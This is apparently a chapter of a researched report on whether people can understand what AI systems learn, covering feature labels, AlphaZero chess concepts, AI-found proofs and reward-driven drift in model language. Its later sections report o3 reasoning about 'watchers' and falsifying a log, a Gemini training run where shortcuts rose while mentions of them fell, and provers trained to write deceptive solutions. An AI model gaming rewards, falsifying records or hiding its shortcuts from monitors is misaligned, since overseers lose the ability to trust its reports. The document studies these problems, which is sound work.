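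A commenter on the post, who had worked on similar research, replied that strong activations matter more. Removing weak activations harms a model's predictions, but less than removing strong ones. How much of a feature a label covers therefore depends on whether activations are counted equally or weighted by strength. Suppose that a tenth of a feature's activations have a strength of 10 and fit the label, and the rest have a strength of 1 and don't. The label is right for 10% of the activations, but for 53% of their total strength and 92% of their total squared strength. Because variance depends on squared strength, labels could cover most of the variance while being wrong for most activations.

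Philosophers call one part of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If something in a mind responds to dogs and also to distant wolves, it might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "dog or distant wolf" and be right every time. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle which is true, and that the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis consists of correlations. Feature labels have the same problem. The bridge feature might represent a human concept, with weak activations that are just noise, or it might represent a concept that people don't have, with strong activations that cover only the part they recognize.

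The paper recommends studying what a system does with a representation. Anthropic did some of this by forcing the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, after which Claude kept talking about the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths, since the network never produces such a high value by itself. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about their features for lying and deception, because a model may represent the concept of lying without telling any lies.

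Labels also give little assurance that the list of concepts is complete. The same post looked for matches for 22 safety-related features from the smallest autoencoder among those Anthropic had listed for the largest, and found seven. Features for phishing attacks, betrayal and spying on people had no listed counterpart. A commenter objected that Anthropic's list was probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a full search would find at least some of the missing ones. That seems likely, so seven is probably a minimum. But someone relying on the method to find dangerous concepts would need to know in advance that it won't miss any.

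Researchers could test the labels by rebuilding the layer's activations from the labeled features alone, leaving out activations that don't fit the labels. They would then run the rest of the model on the result and measure how much perplexity rises. If perplexity rose to the level of a model a tenth the size, the labels would explain roughly what the smaller model can do, but not what makes the larger one better.

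## Can people understand ideas that a model finds first?

In the drug trial example, whether people could understand the model depended on whether a pharmacologist could learn the regularity it had found. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test with chess grandmasters.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that strong players don't have, and then tried to teach those ideas to four of the best players in the world (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

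They assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find sophisticated ideas, they picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others that it had considered and rejected. If an idea explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. They therefore looked for a list of weights **v** such that, at every move *t*,

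**v** · **a**<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ **v** · **b**<sub>*t*</sub>

where **a**<sub>*t*</sub> and **b**<sub>*t*</sub> are the activations on the chosen and the rejected line. Of the lists that satisfy this, they wanted the one with the smallest total size, which usually sets most of the weights to zero. (A list of nothing but zeros would also satisfy it, so the search has to rule that out.)

Suppose a layer has two activations. Along the line AlphaZero chose, they are (3, 1) and then (4, 2). Along the line it rejected, they are (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The weights (1, 0) work because the first activation is higher on the chosen line at both moves. The weights (0, 1) fail because at the second move the second activation is lower on the chosen line, at 2 rather than 3. Whatever the first activation represents is therefore a candidate for why AlphaZero chose that line.

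Many candidates were ideas people already had, or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether another player could learn each idea. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

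The second filter was for novelty. They recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and tried to rebuild **v** from the main patterns in each set:

novelty = ‖**v** − **v**<sub>human</sub>‖² − ‖**v** − **v**<sub>AlphaZero</sub>‖²

Here **v**<sub>human</sub> and **v**<sub>AlphaZero</sub> are the closest matches they could build from a given number of patterns. They kept an idea only if the score was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed 27.1% of the ideas that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. But the score measures only what appears in human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that is rarely played.

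The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

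| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. On one idea, a player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one of these puzzles, the player moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. The pawn push weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still come out ahead. After seeing the calculations, the player called AlphaZero's move "clever".

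The experiment was small, with four players and 103 answers, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also concede that the players may have learned only to expect strange moves, although grandmasters look for those anyway. A comparison group could have tested this, but the grandmasters had none, whereas the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions.

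### How far the chess result carries over

AlphaZero learned from no human games, so the grandmasters' progress can't be explained by AlphaZero having trained on human text. More likely, they had a lot in common with the program because both had learned the same game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in the network. This fits the idea that different learners arrive at certain concepts because they are learning about the same world, at least in the case of chess.

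AlphaZero is an easier case than a language model in most ways, although it can't explain anything. People have studied chess for centuries, a computer can score the answers, and every idea eventually leads to a move on a 64-square board. The filters also selected ideas that another network could learn from examples. The result therefore shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's ideas, but not how many they could learn.

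A model's priorities may be harder for people to learn than its tricks. One idea that a player didn't learn from AlphaZero was to value space above winning back material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a training puzzle but rejected its move in the test because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often uses considerations that people know but weighs them differently, and that it doesn't follow rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early.

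Another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, suggests a larger gap. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. They take this to mean that the network's thinking becomes alien as it approaches a decision. But the last layers only have to produce a move, so the network may have already used the human concepts and no longer need to represent them.

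### A new word for a new idea

The grandmasters learned from examples, so we can infer little from their success about whether language could have conveyed the same ideas. Schut and colleagues doubt that existing words would have been enough. They argue that any description of a new idea makes it resemble old ones, and that a truly new idea may need its own term.

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, also helped develop a way to add such terms to a language model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the new word and left all the original model's parameters unchanged. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word described, and a response of that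 kind, such as a single sentence. The model could learn what the word meant only from how it was used in these examples.

Gemma's answers to the test questions normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training responses averaged 1.2. Adding the new word to the request closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across seven such concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap.

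The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. Gemma had never seen a definition, but its descriptions of the word for wrong answers included "a digital shrug". To test a description, the researchers put it into the request in place of the word and measured the effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Descriptions that a second model had compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average. The worst result was 32%, for a word that made Gemma say "like" very often, although the word itself worked fully.

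A description can pass the plug-in test even if people can't understand it. In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and it suggested "lack". When they requested "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" passes the plug-in test because it conveys the idea from one model to another, but it doesn't tell a person what kind of answer is meant. To test whether a description works for people, researchers would have to check whether people who read it can predict the model's answers.

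People had also chosen the seven concepts and could already name them. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to an unfamiliar idea by teaching Gemma a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time after learning the word, compared with 28% when it had only seen a few examples in the prompt. The experiment measured whether Gemma could use the idea, which is easier than explaining what the answers have in common.

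In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, Hewitt argues that current human languages cannot adequately describe what models learn. He also says that nobody yet knows when models can describe a new word correctly. A new word would at least let people ask about an idea, combine it with others and look for exceptions, but they would still have to learn what the word means, perhaps from examples, as the grandmasters did.

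### Proofs that computers checked before people understood them

Mathematics provided a natural experiment in 2026, when AI systems settled several famous problems and people then tried to understand the answers. Most of the answers came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so people can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those proofs are better evidence that people understood the original than a careful reading would be, because simplifying a proof usually requires knowing which parts it doesn't need. The evidence would be weaker if AI systems did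 most of the simplifying.

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on typical inputs. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of Claude. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers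 read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation, and that three separate checking programs accepted the formal version. That version depends on more than 55,000 definitions and theorems, presumably most of them from the existing Lean library. The paper can be so short because Claude and its readers share much of human mathematics.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was much harder to follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge said the written version was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann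 Hypothesis*), which would take 12 years to read at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People have since made uneven progress. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The argument derives the hypothesis from a bound on certain sums over primes, using methods that specialists know well. The hard part is proving the bound, which takes extremely long chains of constructions. Less than two weeks after the release, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on other people's simplification and exposition but omits the proof of one arithmetic estimate it needs.

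Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, Claude's proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. Zador is not a mathematician, and experts are still reading the proof. But if he is right, it is an extreme example of a text that no human can take in even though it uses only human concepts.

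These cases probably make AI mathematics look easier to understand than it is, because famous problems attract the best readers. Torres mentions that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Few of those results will get as much attention as the Riemann proof, which was the subject of a packed lecture in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

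In September, before any of these four results, 25 Fields Medalists objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Terence Tao, one of the signers, had argued in a lecture that summer for giving more credit to "proof digestion", which means explaining a result and finding the right proof instead of the first one. By this standard, the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis were valuable even though they didn't change what was known to be true.

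### Understanding an answer without knowing where it came from

A mathematician who follows the five-page invariant subspace paper will know why the operator works, but not what led Claude to try it. The gap is even wider for the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about reversing certain polynomial maps that had been open since 1939. Alpöge and the model Claude Fable 5 disproved it in July with a single map, announced in a 216-character post, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Others had verified it by the next morning, Fortune (2026) reports. Mathematicians can check the map by calculation, but the calculation doesn't show how anyone would think of it.

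People's papers also leave out the false starts. A theorem, for example, is equally useful however somebody found it, but how a model found its answer matters a lot to anyone who wants to predict what it will do with the next problem. The grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas without learning how its network arrives at them, and afterwards they still failed to find its move in more than half of the puzzles.

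Anthropic published material on both questions in August, after Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic (2026), two of its mathematicians studied and validated the paper. Anthropic also released a shorter proof for human readers, Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result, and transcripts of its work. The explanation may be right, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 is a reason to compare it with the transcripts, although they contain only what Claude wrote down.

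Sometimes people understand the method but not the answer. Chess programs use tables that give the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. A computer builds these tables by working through all the possibilities, which is easy to explain. But the tables contain wins that take 50 moves, and often nobody can explain why a particular move is right, except that all the others are worse.

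### Domains where explanations could run out

David Manheim, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks the structure of some domains keeps even superhuman work intelligible, while other domains may have no such limit. Superhuman chess is still chess, so people can watch AlphaZero's games and mostly see what it is doing. A city designed by a superhuman planner would probably make sense too, because a city is bad if its residents can't find their way around it. In other domains, the best solution might look like noise to people however long they studied it, though Manheim isn't sure that such solutions exist.

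A reader objected that the endgame tables make part of chess itself unintelligible. Manheim replied that the tables come from exhaustive search, not greater insight. Such a search is hopeless in a domain as large as virus design, where even a superhuman system would need good ideas about where to look. He is more worried about ideas like move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, astonishing the commentators. People may have come to understand that move by changing how they think about Go. If a model kept finding such ideas in biology or persuasion, and people couldn't learn them, it could do things in those fields that nobody else could follow.

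*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the Riemann proof might be the move 37 of mathematics. The proof also makes Manheim's line harder to draw. Mathematics has as much structure as any domain, and a person can follow any single step of a formal proof, but a proof can still have too many steps for a person to follow. The five-page proof and the 60,000-page one belong to the same domain. Whether people can understand a result may therefore depend less on its domain than on whether it has a short explanation that somebody finds. Mathematicians expect to shorten the Riemann proof a great deal, but some of the wins in the endgame tables may have no short explanation.

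Another of Manheim's readers was more hopeful, and pointed out that someone from the 16th century could learn how a nuclear bomb works from a good enough teacher. But that person could not have predicted the bomb, and would need a teacher willing to explain it. Manheim's own example is a treatment that reverses aging. A model might explain to doctors how the treatment works, but unless they could also follow how the model had ruled out harmful effects that might appear decades later, they would have to trust the model or wait to find out.

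## Does training by reward pull a model's language away from ordinary English?

Doctors can follow a model's account of an anti-aging treatment only if the model uses words roughly as they do. Pretraining pushes it to do so, because a network that treated "therefore" as a synonym for "perhaps" would predict human text badly, and training would correct it. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it rewards only the answer.

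Reward can also make a word more common by chance. In one common method, the model answers each problem several times, and every token in a response gets the same credit, equal to that response's reward minus the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so each token in a right response gets +0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25. If the word "vantage" appears once in each of two right responses and two wrong ones, its credit adds up to +1. The model becomes more likely to write "vantage", even though the word didn't help it reach the answer. On other problems, chance will make the word less likely, but the reward does nothing to return the word to its ordinary rate once it has moved.

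### What holds the wording in place

Developers can add an anchor. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and penalize the new model for writing text that the copy would have found unlikely. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, write the usual objective as

*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

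Here *R* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy. KL measures how far the model has diverged from the copy. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable a text is under the model than under the copy, averaged over texts the model writes. The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for a given divergence.

If two wordings earn the same reward, the best solution to this objective keeps them in the same proportion as the frozen copy. If one earns slightly more, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference in reward. Suppose the copy uses each wording half the time, but one is a token shorter and the developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each token. With β at 0.04, the shorter wording's share rises to 56%. With β at 0.01 it rises to 73%, and with β at 0.001 to 99.995%.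 A small β can therefore let a trivial difference in reward almost eliminate a wording that people would choose in some contexts. When β is zero, there is no best solution, and the wording keeps shifting throughout training.

Clark and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model had to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, and a program accepted either of two equivalent phrasings, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". Without an anchor or a length penalty, both phrasings earned the same reward, and chance determined how often the model used each. Runs that differed only in their random seeds ended up using the shorter phrasing anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

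Without the anchor, adding any length penalty made every run settle on the shorter phrasing. The model then left out "that" more than 98% of the time in both constructions where training had offered the choice, whereas people tend to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. With an anchor of 0.04, the preference for brevity grew more gradually. It also spread to constructions the training had not included, such as "sure (that) the door was locked". Of four less closely related choices, only one shifted, and only without the anchor. In that case, the model used "the old house's roof" more often in place of "the roof of the old house".

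The experiment shows that training by reward can change grammar nobody was trying to change. It doesn't show a model becoming illegible, since both phrasings in each pair are good English. The anchor penalizes useful changes along with arbitrary ones, which gives developers a reason to keep its weight low.

### From haggling agents to mixed languages

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained two programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The programs first learned to imitate human negotiators, and then were rewarded for good deals. When the researchers used reward to adjust both programs at once, the programs' language diverged from human language because neither had to stay intelligible to a human partner. The researchers addressed this by adjusting only one program and leaving the other as it was after learning from humans.

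The same thing happened with a large language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025). DeepSeek trained it by reward straight after pretraining, without first showing it examples of well-written reasoning. It learned to solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, the company added fine-tuning on readable reasoning and a language-consistency reward, based on the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered the model's scores.

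That small loss might suggest that mixing languages had helped the model think. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, its author pointed out another possibility. A bilingual mathematician's private notes would also break the rule, so a model that had merely learned to imitate such notes would lose something too when developers forced it to follow the rule.

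### "Vantage", "illusions" and "watchers"

The best-documented drift in a commercial model is in the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, which users normally can't see. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first. It later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever might be grading or monitoring it from outside the task.

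The model came to use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. Across five tests, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". One passage reads, "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test".

Schoen works at Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models might covertly pursue their own goals, and he may have read more raw model reasoning than almost anyone. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he estimates that words like "vantage" and "illusions" make good sense about a third of the time. The model at first used these words about as often as they appear in web text from 2017, but their frequency rose sharply during training. They were even more common on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, than on tests of the model's behavior, so they can't be mainly a way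 of talking about being watched.

His team first tried to compile a dictionary and failed, because the meaning of each word depended too much on context. "Illusions" didn't consistently mean deception, though it never seemed to mean something unrelated, such as a truck. He compares the result to notes he types on his phone, which make sense to him.

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had guessed that a length penalty forced the model to be brief, but he noted that the model also copies out whole questions already in its context, which a strong penalty should eliminate first. Schoen agreed that the model seems to have plenty of room for extra words. He guesses that its vocabulary drifts because nothing pushes it back toward standard English. This fits the runs in Clark and colleagues' experiment in which chance alone determined the grammar. A length penalty may still explain the clipped sentences,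 even if it doesn't explain the strange words.

In practice, the problem is that the words are ambiguous. OpenAI's post reports that noticing that "watchers" referred to oversight took extensive manual review. A search for "grader" or "monitor" would have missed those passages. Words used this loosely often allow an innocent reading of apparent misconduct, and Schoen says that checking each case for one was the most time-consuming part of an earlier project.

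Fabien Roger had expected English to survive because a half-built private language earns no reward. The o3 case suggests that a model could still move away from English by changing the meanings of familiar words a little at a time, because it would have a working language at every step. Most of o3's text remains English, however, and would easily pass Roger's test of being at least a little bit English.

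### A new language or old shorthand?

The LessWrong post argues that much of the odd writing in chains of thought comes from people. In its example, DeepSeek-V3.2 works on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. DeepSeek's training penalized this model for length and rewarded it for keeping to one language. As the reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names, which looks like the start of a compressed language.

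But the abbreviations didn't save any tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are each one token for the model, while "Dg" and "Fs" are each two. Writing out the words in one abbreviated passage reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. People shorten words because they write letter by letter, and a model that imitates their notes will do the same even when this uses more tokens.

Occasional Chinese phrases support the same conclusion. In one chain of thought, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so a person typing Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. The model must have learned this mistake from text that people typed, since it doesn't type by sound itself.

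This is good evidence against a new language in DeepSeek's models. It also supports the human-text argument, because even the messy parts of the reasoning have precedents in human writing. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning will be readable, because the training text includes hasty notes that their own writers could barely decipher a month later, and reward can push a model toward that kind of writing as easily as toward textbook prose.

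It also doesn't cover o3. Several people replied to the post that nobody's notes contain "disclaim disclaim illusions". One of them, who had worked on the o3 research, added that the repetitive loops seemed to come mostly from safety training, in which OpenAI had trained directly on the written reasoning. They said reinforcement learning for capability had produced the shifts in meaning with fewer loops.

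Observers disagree about how typical o3 is. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported illegible reasoning from Qwen and DeepSeek models as well. The post's author read hundreds of chains of thought from open models and could not get similar results in any natural way. Another participant, who had used many of the same models, found Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi all far easier to read than o3, though some were more capable. If that is right, greater capability alone does not make reasoning unreadable, and accidents of one company's training may explain much of the problem.

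Defenders of the drift theory replied that readable reasoning is weak evidence against it unless people know how the developer got it. A company may have fine-tuned the model on readable examples, or started it from the readable reasoning of an earlier model. According to the discussion, Anthropic accidentally let its graders see the written reasoning of several models during part of their training. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because defenders can say of any readable model that someone cleaned up its reasoning. The obvious experiment is to train the same model twice, once with its reasoning hidden from every grader and once with it visible to them.

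There are also signs that drift can come back. One participant quoted the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5 but still a small share. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the model got stuck in loops.

### Denser prose in the answers

Most people read a model's answers but never see its chain of thought. Clark and colleagues examined answers from nine recent models: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They collected casual chats, coding sessions and essays, added five small open models for comparison, and counted grammatical features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading. Many of these features let a writer use fewer words.

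| Feature | Example from a model | A longer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |

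They also measured the distance between grammatically related words, and how often a model put two words side by side that never appear that way in a large reference collection.

All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often gave verbs such as "expect" or "misunderstand" an inanimate subject. In conversation, most also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns together and used more clauses without "that". The comparison with people is rough, because the human text for conversation was film and television subtitles, which tend to cover different topics from chats with a model. The results on inanimate subjects and rare combinations come from comparisons with essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, and skilled adult writers might have been closer to the models.

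A second comparison avoids the problem of finding matching human text. The researchers used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said the same thing more plainly. For nearly all the recent models, the translated versions had fewer rare word pairs, and usually fewer nouns used as verbs and fewer inanimate subjects. Translation flattens any distinctive style, and would presumably remove some features of a good novelist's sentences too, but it can't explain the whole result, because text from the Llama models and the untuned version of Olmo changed much less.

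Olmo best separates the effect of training from the effect of scale, because all three versions that Clark and colleagues tested have 7 billion parameters. The gap in rare word combinations between the original and the translation was larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the pretrained version. It was larger still in the version trained to reason, where it was as large as in the frontier models. Training after pretraining can therefore make prose denser even when the model's size stays the same.

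The trend can reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. The effects were also smaller in essays than in chats and coding sessions. The researchers suspect that long exchanges encourage compression, just as people who work together stop spelling things out. The study shows that models favor constructions known to slow readers down, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to read the text, so they did not measure how much understanding readers lose.

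Their explanation is that rewards for verifiable answers favor packing information into few tokens. Training on human preferences is a less likely cause, because earlier research found that it rewards longer responses. The experiment with Qwen shows that rewards for verifiable answers can have this effect. It is uncertain whether they produced the style of Claude or GPT-5.6, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the rewards they use.

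### Paying for clarity

Reward can also make a model's writing easier for people to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only for correct answers to school math problems made its solutions harder for people to check. They then set up a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it.

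Over several rounds, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at catching errors in the deceptive ones. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems correctly than a model trained only for correctness, so the gain in clarity came with a loss of accuracy. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) applies a similar standard to chains of thought. It argues that developers should assess them partly by how well weaker models can use them, for example when a weaker model monitors a stronger one.

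For a math solution, this kind of clarity is most of what a reader needs. If every step is clear and correct, it hardly matters how the model found the solution. But how a model reaches its answer matters a great deal when people read its chain of thought to find out what it is doing, and in that case rewarding good-looking text can do harm.

In a small training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here means a solution that earns the reward without doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run didn't contribute to any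 released model. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, the number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, but someone who judged it by how often it did so would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

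OpenAI faced a harder version of the same problem with o3. In one test, which gave the model a strong reason to falsify a log, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs late in its capability training and in 0.7% by release. The share of runs in which it reasoned about hidden oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about being watched.

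### A clear page can still mislead

The reasoning in Google's run became less faithful, but nothing suggests that it became harder to read. By contrast, o3's odd words may faithfully reflect what the model is working out, even though a reader can't tell exactly what they mean.

Common measures can miss this difference. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a chain of thought on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 would do well on both, since a reader could follow it and get the right sum. A high score can rule out gibberish and missing steps, but not a plausible argument that the model never used.

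Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured something closer to faithfulness. They altered questions in ways that could change a model's answer, such as by adding a hint, and had a second model judge from the written reasoning whether the alteration had affected the answer. Their score multiplies the share of affected answers that the judge correctly identifies by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies. A judge that identifies 80% of the affected answers and 70% of the unaffected ones scores 0.56.

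They applied this to two models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, while training them with rewards for accuracy and format alone. In the first 300 steps, the average score rose by up to 0.11 with math problems and up to 0.15 with a mixture of all their training data. By step 800, it had fallen by 0.04 with math and risen another 0.09 with the mixture. They measured these later changes from the early peak, which may have been partly luck, so the slowdown probably looks a little sharper than it was. So training by reward doesn't inevitably make reasoning a worse guide, at least in small models and short runs, and the choice of training problems matters. Better performance on the tasks predicted the score poorly.

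However, Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the written reasoning. Dalton's results on written carries in Olmo-3 were more encouraging on that point. Together with Clark and colleagues' findings on the same family of models, they suggest that further training can make a model's prose harder to read while some of its written steps matter more to its answers.

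Given cases like these, Schoen worries less about garbled reasoning than about reasoning that "looks very nice and normal", because garbled text suggests that nobody trained the model to make its thoughts look acceptable. His argument is sound as a warning about polished text, and the Google run supports it, but it is a much weaker reason to trust garbled text. OpenAI trained directly on o3's written reasoning before releasing the model, and someone who worked on the research says that most of the "disclaim disclaim illusions" came from that training.

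## How much do larger models think without putting it into words?

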